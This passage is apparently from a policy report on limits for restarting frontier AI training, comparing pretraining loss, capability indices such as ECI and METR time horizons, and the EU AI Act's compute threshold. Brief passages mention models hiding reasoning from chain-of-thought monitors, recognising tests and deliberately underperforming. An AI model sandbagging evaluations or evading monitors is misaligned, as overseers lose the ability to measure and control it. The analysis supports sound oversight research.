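Pachocki's side worries that a stronger base model can do more without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less evidence for monitors that read the written reasoning. Kaplan concedes much of this. OpenAI has found that the range of tasks a model can do without written reasoning grows as loss falls, and it reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning has become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was also better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan replies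 that better pretraining can improve the monitoring models too, and judges that capping pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning uncapped is the greater risk. His argument depends on monitors improving as fast as the models they monitor, and neither company has offered much evidence that they do.

Still, the two companies partly agree about loss. Kaplan describes Pachocki as wanting limits based on loss "and other measurements", and Kaplan himself would keep loss as an early warning. He would add a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how far people remain involved. Both companies have committed to having outside evaluators work inside them, and these evaluators would test unreleased models. Companies would also wait some days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research.

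In a restart, a developer would measure loss during pretraining and stop if it fell to the limit. It would then measure AECI during and after reinforcement learning. A model that crossed either limit would go to a gate for evaluation. With limits of 0.89 for loss and 140 for AECI, GPT-4.5 would have gone to the evaluators because of its loss, and o1 and o3 because of their AECI scores.

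## A capability index in place of any compute unit

A limit on AECI would have caught o1 and o3, which a limit on loss would have missed. A rule could go further and use only a capability score. Training could continue until a model scored a set number of points above the last one that evaluators approved, and then stop for a gate. If the approved model scored 164 and the step were 5 points, the limit would be 169. Nobody would have to count FLOP or estimate an efficiency factor, because a point gained through better data or reinforcement learning would count the same as one gained through more compute.

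This approach depends on a suitable score. A single benchmark is not enough, because models often reach the top of its range within a few years or even months. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale.

### From test results to points

The method comes from Ho and colleagues, whose 2025 paper also produced the estimate of a 6× yearly gain in efficiency. Each model has an ability S, and each benchmark has a difficulty d and a steepness a. The score that a model should get on a benchmark is

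score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (S − d)))

which draws an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Much weaker models score close to zero and much stronger ones close to 100 per cent. On a steep benchmark, a small rise in ability takes a model most of the way from one end to the other.

An invented benchmark has a difficulty (d) of 2.3 and a steepness (a) of 4. Ho and colleagues give Claude 3.5 Sonnet an ability (S) of 1.81, so a × (S − d) is −1.96 and the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^1.96), or about 12 per cent. The table gives expected scores, calculated the same way, for two stronger models and for three hypothetical ones.

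| Model | Ability S | ECI | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 | 12% |
| o3 | 2.51 | 147 | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 | 80% |
| 5 points above GPT-5 | 2.86 | 155 | 90% |
| 10 points above GPT-5 | 3.07 | 160 | 96% |
| 15 points above GPT-5 | 3.28 | 165 | 98% |

In practice, researchers start with the scores, and a fitting program searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that together best reproduce them. Ho and colleagues worked with 1,324 scores. A model from 2022 and one from 2025 may have no test in common, but models from the years between have scores on some of the tests used for each, which is enough to place both on the same scale.

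Test scores don't determine where the scale starts or how large a unit is, since adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues therefore gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. The public index stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which makes one unit of ability equal to about 24 points. Epoch AI has since changed the fitting procedure to produce better-justified estimates of uncertainty, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

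Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Lee reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

### What a 5-point step would allow

At 14 points a year, the frontier moves 5 points in a little over four months.

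A 5-point step is also roughly equivalent to a 4× step in effective compute. Five points are 0.21 units of ability. At the average slope of the Llama families, 0.168, gaining that much with an unchanged method takes e^(0.21/0.168), or about 3.5, times the compute. The slopes of the individual families give 2.9× to 5.8×.

Anthropic's AECI provides a recent series to try this on. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference note on the organisation, Anthropic adapted the public method and now fits about 300 models to hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. 机器之心 gives these scores for 2026:

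| Model | Released | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Yes | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | Yes | 174.6 |
| Internal model, August | No | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | Yes | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | Yes | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | No | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | No | 186.3 |

Suppose evaluators had approved Fable 5 in June and set the limit 5 points higher, at 174.9. If the rule covered only released models, Fable 5.1 would have stayed under the limit by 0.3 points. Opus 5.5 would have needed approval, but Fable 5.2, only 2 points better, would not. Meanwhile, Anthropic would have had an unreleased model more than 16 points above the last one evaluators saw before the summer. If the rule also covered unreleased models, the August and September models would both have needed approval, and the November model would then have stayed under the limit by half a point.

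Half a point is far less than anyone can measure. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro an ECI of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If GPT-5 were the last approved model, the limit would be 155. Gemini 3 Pro's central estimate is below that limit, but its true score may well be above it. A cautious office would compare the upper end of the interval with the limit. That would also give developers a reason to run more tests, because a narrower interval would leave them more room under the limit. If the office used the central estimate, a developer would lose nothing by leaving its model's ability uncertain.

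The number of steps also depends on the index. On ECI and AECI, o3 scores 147 and 149, while Fable 5.1 scores 164 and 174.6. Going from o3 to Fable 5.1 therefore takes three full 5-point steps on ECI, the public index, and five on AECI, Anthropic's own. According to the reference note, the two aren't directly comparable, because few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones. Anthropic also tests Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. If each company kept its own index, a 5-point step would mean something different at each.

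### METR's measures

METR's *time horizon* uses a more natural unit, human working time. METR records how long people take to complete a large set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes 50% of the time. A rule could open a gate whenever the horizon doubled. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, a gain of 5 ECI points multiplies the horizon by about 2.2, so the two rules would have been similar for models up to GPT-5.

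Time horizon estimates become imprecise when the horizon is long. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three doublings. The model had solved nearly all of METR's tasks, few of the remaining ones were very long, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a human instead of measuring it.

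Relative measurements of time horizons are more reliable than absolute ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and allowed for uncertainty in human completion times. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. A step defined as a multiple of the last approved model's horizon is therefore safer than a fixed ceiling such as 40 hours.

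Even equal multiples of a time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

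METR also has its own capability index, called MCI. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports the trend in its title and adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR included much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these are closer to the research that people worry about automating, but METR needs experts to grade them, and experts are slower than an automatic check and may disagree.

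### Equal steps and unequal danger

The step from 150 to 155 on the index equals the step from 165 to 170 only because of the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues chose. Another curve could fit the same results about as well and rank the models in nearly the same order, but space them differently. If the conversion from scores to time horizons still held at higher scores, the lower step would lengthen the horizon from 3 hours to 6.5 hours, and the upper one from 31 hours to 67. Someone who cares about how much work a model can do unsupervised might not treat these steps as equal.

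A danger may also appear suddenly at a particular score. Suppose a model needs a score of 168 to carry out a serious cyberattack without help. The step from 165 to 170 then adds all of that risk, even though it is the same size as the step from 160 to 165. Nobody knows these thresholds beforehand, so evaluators still have to test for specific dangers at each gate, and they can use the index only to decide when to test.

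A single capability score is least informative about specialized models. By Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164. Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering, 167 to 164, while Astra scores 170 in mathematics. If the main fear is that AI will automate AI research, the overall score probably ranks these two models in the wrong order.

A more lopsided model could avoid the gate altogether. If an index weighted ten fields equally, a 30-point jump in biology alone would raise the total by 3 points, and the developer could carry on training. ECI isn't a simple average, but it would dilute the jump in a similar way. The natural fix is to set a limit for each field as well as for the total, and Epoch AI already calculates separate scores for mathematics and software. But those scores use fewer benchmarks, so they should be less certain. Ho and colleagues also think their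 collection of benchmarks leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and a rule about biological weapons would need tests that may not be publicly available.

Whoever selects the benchmarks also sets their weights. If an office split one benchmark into two similar halves, it would roughly double that benchmark's influence on every model's score without adding any questions.

Scores can overstate usefulness too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of its index.

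### When the tests run out

On the invented benchmark above, moving from 150 to 155 on the index raises the score by 10 percentage points, but moving from 160 to 165 raises it by only 2. If 4 per cent of the official answers were wrong, a perfect model would score 96 per cent, and the benchmark couldn't distinguish a model at 160 from one at 200. Combining many benchmarks helps as long as some are still hard for the best models.

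New and very hard benchmarks have the opposite problem. Almost every model scores near zero on them, where the curve is flat, so the scores provide little information for the fit. Ho and colleagues think the fit overestimates the difficulty of these tests. The scale is therefore least reliable at the top, where a gate would be. A halt would at least give researchers time to write harder tests before anyone needed them.

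Each addition also refits the whole index. Epoch AI lists o1 at 142.3 in one published table and 142.7 in another. This difference is harmless, but it could grow if the set of benchmarks changed a lot. An office should rescore the last approved model together with the new one rather than compare the new score with an archived one.

### Capability is known only after training

The main objection to this unit is that a developer can score a model only after training it. If the new model scores 15 points higher than the last, the developer has unintentionally broken the limit and has a model that nobody has approved.

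A developer could forecast the score by training small versions of a new model, plotting their ability against the logarithm of compute, and extending the line to the full run. But judging by the Llama slopes, ten times the compute could add 7 to 11 points, so extending the line by a single factor of ten leaves an uncertainty of almost a whole step. The developer could reduce that uncertainty by measuring the slope of its own method.

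The published record on forecasting is mixed. Kaplan says that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but this leaves out what reinforcement learning adds later. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting AI agents' benchmark scores and checked them against past results. Some methods predict the score directly from compute or release date, while others first predict a general measure of ability and derive the score from that. Apollo Research explains that, for the published forecasts on software, cybersecurity and AI research tasks, the team used release date to predict a model's rating in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers, and then used that rating to predict the benchmark score.

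This works while the field keeps moving at its usual pace. After a halt, the date would no longer indicate the state of the art, and new methods would mean that the old relationship between compute and ability no longer held. A restart would probably face both problems.

Forecasts of the general trend have tended to be too low lately, which is the worse direction of error when setting a limit. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best scores up to September 2024, a date they chose as the hardest case. The line slightly underestimated the following year's scores because reasoning models arrived just then. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours. Within two months, Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours, up from about 5 for its predecessor, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. Both forecasts were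 too low because models began improving faster.

Developers can also measure capability instead of forecasting it. They routinely save copies of a model, called checkpoints, while it trains, and evaluators could test each one. At the average Llama slope, a 25 per cent increase in compute adds about one point, so tests at that spacing would show that a model had crossed the limit soon after it did. A raw checkpoint is weaker than the finished product, however, so the developer would have to post-train a copy before each test. Testing would also have to continue through reinforcement learning, which put o1 about 15 points, or three steps, above GPT-4o on the same base model.

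The most cautious reply is to start small whenever methods have changed, as Hillebrandt proposed. Suppose the last approved model took 10^26 FLOP and researchers then improved their methods for two years. With efficiency gains of 10× a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP could already match that model, so the developer starts there. If the finished model scores 10 points below the approved one, 15 points remain before the limit. At the steepest Llama slope, gaining 15 points takes about 23 times the compute, so the next run could use up to roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, with tests along the way.

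This is the best of the three replies, because it needs no estimate of efficiency beyond a starting guess, which the first test corrects. The trial uses 1 per cent of the old run's compute. The approach assumes that the new method gains no more from scale than the Llama models did. An invention that helps mainly in large runs could still raise capability more than expected, so there is reason to take the second stage in smaller jumps. The approach also brings back a FLOP count to restrain each run, though the limit itself is not set in FLOP.

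### Scores that come out too low

A capability index depends on evaluators finding out what a model can do, and poor prompts, weak tools or too little inference compute would hide part of it. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, and a model could in principle do worse on purpose. A developer under a capability limit has an incentive not to look for the best prompt, so evaluators would need to elicit the model's abilities themselves. These problems affect any evaluation, but when steps are measured in capability they distort the unit itself, whereas a FLOP count does not depend on how the model behaves.

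### Anthropic's several measures

Because any single number has weaknesses, Kaplan proposes tracking a capability index such as ECI alongside loss and his other measures. He most wants to prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight, which a general index measures only indirectly.

Don't Worry About the Vase complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests to loss but had not named a concrete alternative metric. Kaplan has since named one in his essay, but neither 机器之心's account of his proposal nor Pachocki's outline gives any measure a score at which a company would have to stop. A list of measures can guide a company's judgement, but a binding rule needs numbers and a way to handle disagreement between measures. The safest arrangement is to let any one measure trigger a gate, though this would cause more false alarms.

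Ho and colleagues simulated sudden accelerations in progress to test whether their method could detect them. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. When progress had not accelerated, it still reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. That false-positive rate is tolerable if a detection leads to a closer look, but not if it stops a training run for months.

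The speed of progress also affects how gates would work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic has gained ECI points about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimates that AI systems doing research probably caused most of the speedup. Anthropic's unreleased models gained 10.5 AECI points between August and November, or 5 points about every six weeks. At that pace, if an evaluation took two months, developers would spend more time waiting at gates than training between them, and they would press for quicker evaluations or larger steps.

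## The EU's adjustable compute threshold

Whatever unit a restart uses, somebody has to revise its numbers as methods improve. California left that to its legislature, while the European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act without a new law. The Act shows what happens when a public body has that power, although it doesn't limit how much anyone may train.

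### A presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

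The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a developer use actual or forecast benchmark scores to contest the presumption and argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The developer has to supply the evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. The developer can't cite safeguards as an argument, because the risks they are meant to control still exist.

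Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the compute threshold. The Commission expects them to estimate its training compute before pretraining starts, which they can do because they reserve the compute in advance.

The meaning of "most advanced" changes over time, and the Commission says it does not refer to any fixed level of capability. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP, however, stays the same until the Commission amends it by a delegated act, a legal measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. In the wording that Heim and Koessler quote, the Commission "shall adopt" such acts when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Act therefore requires the Commission to consider efficiency, but gives no formula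 or timetable for changing the threshold and no indication of whether to raise or lower it.

The Commission does not appear to have used this power. In early December 2026, more than two years after the Act came into force, the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they mainly gave the EU more time.

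The Commission has been quicker to change a threshold that it controls alone, the lower one its guidelines use to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) compares the consultation draft, which proposed 10^22 FLOP, with the final text of July 2025, which has 10^23. The Commission raised the threshold tenfold within about three months, for reasons unrelated to algorithmic efficiency. It explains that several of the small models behind the draft figure came from academic groups and non-profits and were not typical of the models it wanted to cover.

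### Designating a model below the line

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the model's capabilities and its number of users. A model that reaches 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. Six months after a designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment but has to give new reasons.

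This answers part of Sara Hooker's objection that efficient models fall below a fixed threshold. But designation applies to one model at a time, after someone has noticed that the model is unusually capable, whereas the compute threshold requires developers to report their own models. The Commission also has few people to look for such models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. Days later, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

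### Which compute counts

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. Developers may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and research that helped only because people learned from it. They may also leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. Every operation counts the same, whatever its numerical precision.

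The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published an outside study of these questions, *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, by Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim (2025). The study proposes counting any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

The second question matters for systems that learn from their own attempts. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, learned by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP. Counting only the parameter updates would have left out more than 99 per cent of the compute. Large-scale reinforcement learning on language models raises the same issue, since generating attempts can take a large share of the total compute.

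The study and the guidelines differ on how to count compute for models built from other models. Suppose a developer joins ten models, each trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, into one larger network. Erben and colleagues would normally count only the largest component, so the new model stays under the threshold. They admit that developers could hide compute this way, but had seen no evidence that anyone did. The guidelines appear to require the sum, 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nine times the threshold. Under a rule based on stepwise increases in compute, the choice between these two methods would matter more than most efficiency gains.

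### How wrong a count can be

Erben and colleagues compare the two methods of estimating compute described in the first section, one based on chips and running time and the other on parameters and training tokens. The chip method includes all work run on the hardware, even work that shouldn't count, and can't separate two jobs that share a chip. It also depends on utilisation, which is typically between 20 and 60 per cent. The parameter method can separate the stages of training, but an inspector needs to know the model's design and dataset size.

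The formula 6 × N × D is a good approximation. For Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a detailed calculation that allows for long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6 per cent more. The gap between the two methods is wider, averaging a factor of 1.4 across the 23 models for which both estimates were possible. The study proposes that developers report both estimates and use their geometric mean, which would normally be within about 20 per cent of either. It also proposes that developers need not track minor operations that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total.

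The Commission chose a simpler rule, which lets developers use any method they believe is accurate to within 30 per cent. A company could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that used 1.04 × 10^25, and so stay below the threshold. An error of that size hardly matters for a register of large models.

Errors in the two totals can combine when measuring a step. If a developer reports a 4× increase and both its old and new totals may be off by 30 per cent, the true increase could be anywhere from 2.2× to 7.4×. An inspector could avoid most of this uncertainty by requiring the same method for both runs, because an error of the same proportion in both totals cancels out in the ratio. Even without that requirement, the range is much narrower than for effective compute, where estimates of a single year's gain in efficiency run from 2× to 50×.

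### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, if the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. It made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same amount of extra text takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would cover small changes to large models and miss big changes to small ones.

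Modifiers often don't know the original model's total and can't estimate it. In that case, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk (the Act's term for the class with the extra duties) and a third of 10^23 FLOP if not. If the developer of a 10^26 FLOP model keeps its total secret, the limit for customers who modify the model can therefore fall from 3.3 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

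The one-third limit is generous to outside companies. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on R1-Zero greatly improved the model's mathematics with only a fifth of the compute used to pretrain the base model, so an outside company that did the same to someone else's model would not become its provider. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit and calls the criterion forward-looking. The original developer gets no such allowance, because the Commission treats all the developer's later training as part of the same model and adds that compute to the total.

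### An adjustment framework without an efficiency factor

Erben and colleagues propose setting the threshold by weighing which models the regulator wants to catch, how many it can assess and what the rules cost developers. In practice, their framework starts with the regulator deciding how many of the largest models it can properly examine, perhaps the top 10 to 20. The regulator then sets the threshold to catch about that many until the next review. The compute used for frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold that officials review every six months has to allow for a doubling between reviews.

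Officials would then check the result, and would have reason to raise the threshold if evaluations keep finding little risk in the models above it. Developers should also get advance notice of likely changes, since a training run takes two to six months. The study's executive summary suggests reviews twice a year, while a later chapter leans towards a permanent expert body that could respond faster to a breakthrough.

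Reviewers would consider evidence of better algorithms, but the framework has no efficiency factor or formula for converting an efficiency gain into a new threshold. Erben and colleagues think measuring efficiency experimentally at the frontier would be prohibitively expensive, and ask whether the enforcement authority could pay for some targeted tests. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would cover many older models.

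If the threshold rose 4× a year with the frontier and efficiency improved 3× a year, a developer who stayed just below the threshold could increase its effective compute 12× a year. A yearly 4× step in raw FLOP would allow the same growth.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because 10^25 would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 counts heavily against that advice. With a threshold of 10^26, most of the Claude models released that year would have fallen outside the presumption, and the Commission would have had to designate them one by one. Erben and colleagues had warned that efficiency might start to improve faster than training runs grew, which would require a lower threshold, but they judged in 2025 that compute was still growing faster. They also said they would probably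 have given different advice a year earlier, which is a good reason to review the threshold often.

### Why better algorithms can argue for a higher line

Heim and Koessler distinguish two ways of keeping a threshold current. A regulator can revise a fixed value, as in the EU, or a formula can update the value without officials having to act, for example by keeping it at a tenth of the largest training run so far. Heim and Koessler would still let officials override the formula, because no formula can account in advance for what people will learn about the risks.

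Like the treaty cap, a compute threshold has to fall as fast as efficiency rises to keep covering models of the same capability.

But better algorithms also let more start-ups and universities reach that capability. If the threshold fell as efficiency improved, it would cover a growing number of developers with smaller budgets, and the regulator would have to supervise them all. Heim and Koessler therefore think efficiency gains can also justify raising the threshold. They add that society may learn to cope with a given capability, for instance by using AI to defend against AI-assisted hacking. The threshold would then need to fall at most as fast as efficiency improves.

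They are less convinced by the Act's reference to hardware. Cheaper computing lets more companies afford 10^25 FLOP, which increases the regulator's workload, but it doesn't change what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do or how dangerous it is.

The argument for raising the threshold is much weaker in a restart. An escalation step is supposed to limit how far the next model can go beyond the last one, and that distance stays the same when more companies can afford the run. If there are more applicants than the inspectors can handle, the remedy is to hire more inspectors or issue fewer permits.

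### Counting the models above the line

The workload problem is real, though. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed various compute thresholds. They assumed that the world's AI compute would grow about 4.1× a year and that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go to training models for release. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

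| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models that year within a factor of 10 of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The median forecast is that 32 new models will cross 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and another 48 will in 2028. The 2026 figure is nearly one model for each member of the Commission's evaluation unit.

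Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside its interval. This is limited support because they had fit the model to the same years. Their database leaves out many lesser-known models, which would make the forecast too low, but the forecast also counts some models that will never be on sale in the EU. Companies may also put more of their compute into experiments and less into any single run, as Kaplan describes, in which case fewer models would cross either threshold. A separate forecast by Erben and colleagues, for dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

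### A line tied to the largest model

The last column of the table stays nearly flat, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would catch about 15 new models a year, however large the runs became. That suits a register meant to show officials what the leading developers are doing, since a staff of the same size could handle it every year. The threshold also fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares each model with the most advanced ones.

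Tying the line to the largest run has drawbacks even for a register. The regulator has to know the size of that run, which companies usually keep secret, and Erben and colleagues warn that a leading company could time its disclosures to move the line. The largest run also may not produce the most capable model. GPT-5 took fewer FLOP to train than GPT-4.5, so the older model would have had more influence on the line.

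A relative threshold fails more seriously after a halt. Suppose a rule allowed training runs of up to four times the largest so far. Each completed run at the limit would quadruple it, so three in a row would raise it from 10^26 to 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP without any official deciding that this was safe.

Officials could instead set the cap themselves and use the relative line only to choose which models to evaluate. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the evaluation line would stay at 10^25 throughout the halt, because the largest run wouldn't grow. If efficiency still improved 3× a year, then after two years a model just under the line would nearly match the largest model from before the halt. If officials then raised the cap by one 4× step and a developer used all of it, the evaluation line would rise to 4 × 10^25. A model just under the new line would match one trained with nearly 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP using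 the old methods, more than three times the largest run before the halt, and it wouldn't have to be evaluated.

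## How climate and export-control rules set official conversion factors

People who propose AI treaties generally expect the thresholds to be revised as algorithms improve, but they would change the FLOP limit itself rather than apply an official efficiency factor. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four give numbers, with bans that start from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and all four use raw FLOP or FLOP per second.

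The proposals differ on who should revise the limit. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), has member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it, citing better algorithms and new prompting techniques. Their *Taking control* (2023) leaves updates to an international agency called MAGIC. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that such proposals commonly call for periodic revision.

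An office that wanted an official efficiency factor for AI training would have to look to other fields for a procedure. Climate treaties convert different greenhouse gases into tonnes of CO2, and export controls convert different computers into one measure of speed. Neither system was designed for AI training, so any lesson for AI is an inference.

### A tonne of methane in tonnes of CO2

The secretariat of the UN climate convention gives the conversion in UNFCCC's *Common metrics*:

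CO2 equivalent = M × E

E is the number of tonnes of a gas that a country emits, and M is the official factor for that gas. The formula has the same form as the one for effective compute, with M in place of A.

Governments use the *global warming potential*, or GWP, for M. Methane's GWP is the extra heat that a tonne of methane traps in the 100 years after its release, divided by the extra heat that a tonne of CO2 traps over the same period. At a GWP of 28, 1,000 tonnes of methane count as 28,000 tonnes of CO2.

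A conversion factor gives the right total only when used with the matching counting rule. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives the example of a source that emits 980 tonnes of carbon as CO2 and 20 tonnes as methane. The methane eventually turns into CO2. An accountant can count all 1,000 tonnes of carbon as CO2 and use a factor of 27.0 for the methane, or count only the 980 tonnes and use 29.8, which includes the later CO2. Both methods give about 4,388 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Counting all 1,000 tonnes and also using 29.8 would count the same carbon twice. Mixing counting rules for A and C would be the same kind of mistake.

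### Scientists calculate, governments adopt

The IPCC updates the values in its assessment reports, but they have no legal force until the parties to the treaty adopt them.

| IPCC report | Methane's 100-year value | Official use |
|---|---|---|
| Second (1995) | 21 | Kyoto Protocol targets for 2008 to 2012 |
| Fourth (2007) | 25 | Kyoto's second period, and developed countries' inventories from 2015 |
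| Fifth (2013) | 28 | All countries' reporting under the convention, from the end of 2024 at the latest |
| Sixth (2021) | 27.0, or 29.8 for leaks of fossil methane | None yet; the parties will consider an update by 2028 |

The Fifth Assessment Report also gave a separate value for fossil methane, which the parties left out. The Sixth spreads its methane values over several sections and two volumes, and the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Which methane GWP value do I use?* helps accountants find the right one.

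Under the United Nations' Kyoto Protocol (1997), the parties regularly review each gas's global warming potential (GWP), drawing on the IPCC's work and a scientific committee's advice. A revision applies only to commitments for periods adopted after the revision. Suppose a country with a limit of 100 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent emits 79 million tonnes of CO2 and 1 million tonnes of methane. The country exactly meets its limit if methane's GWP is 21, but at 28 the same emissions count as 107 million tonnes and exceed it. UNFCCC's *In-session technical workshop on findings on emission metrics* (2023) records the IPCC's general warning that changing the metric while keeping the old target can change how demanding the target is.

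The Fifth Assessment Report's value for methane took eleven years to become compulsory. The delay did little harm, because the value had risen only from 25 to 28, well within an uncertainty of around 40 per cent. By contrast, an efficiency factor growing 3× a year would rise about 177,000-fold over the same period.

### The dispute over 100 years

The IPCC's first report, in 1990, offered time horizons of 20, 100 and 500 years for comparing the warming from different gases, as candidates for discussion, and gave none of them special significance. Governments chose 100 years for the Kyoto Protocol. Methane's conversion factor over 20 years is about 80, nearly three times its 100-year value, because methane does most of its warming early.

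The choice of horizon depends on how much people care about warming soon compared with warming later, so no measurement can show which horizon is right. According to the UNFCCC workshop report, a 100-year horizon fits a discount rate of 3 to 5 per cent, meaning that people give future damage that much less weight for each year it is delayed. A 20-year horizon implies a rate of more than 10 per cent.

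Some scientists object to any single multiplier. Lynch, Cain and colleagues favour GWP*, a measure that depends mainly on changes in a country's rate of methane emissions. The farming news site Agriland quotes the IPCC's finding that the 100-year value overstates the effect of steady methane emissions on temperature three- to fourfold over 20 years, and understates the effect of a new source four- to fivefold. A country with a large, stable cattle herd would therefore look much better under GWP*, and one building up a herd would look worse.

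An AI office would face a similar choice when it picked the reference method, scale and test for A. In the training experiments, the same increase in compute can count as 4× against a Transformer and nearly 7× against an LSTM. Researchers can calculate both figures, but the choice between them depends on what the agreement is meant to limit.

### From CTP to APP

Export-control officials need a performance threshold above which a computer requires a licence. For more than a decade the United States used *Composite Theoretical Performance*, or CTP, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). CTP included operations on short numbers and added up the performance of a machine's processors, with a set of discounts. Where processors shared memory, for example, each one after the fastest counted at 75 per cent.

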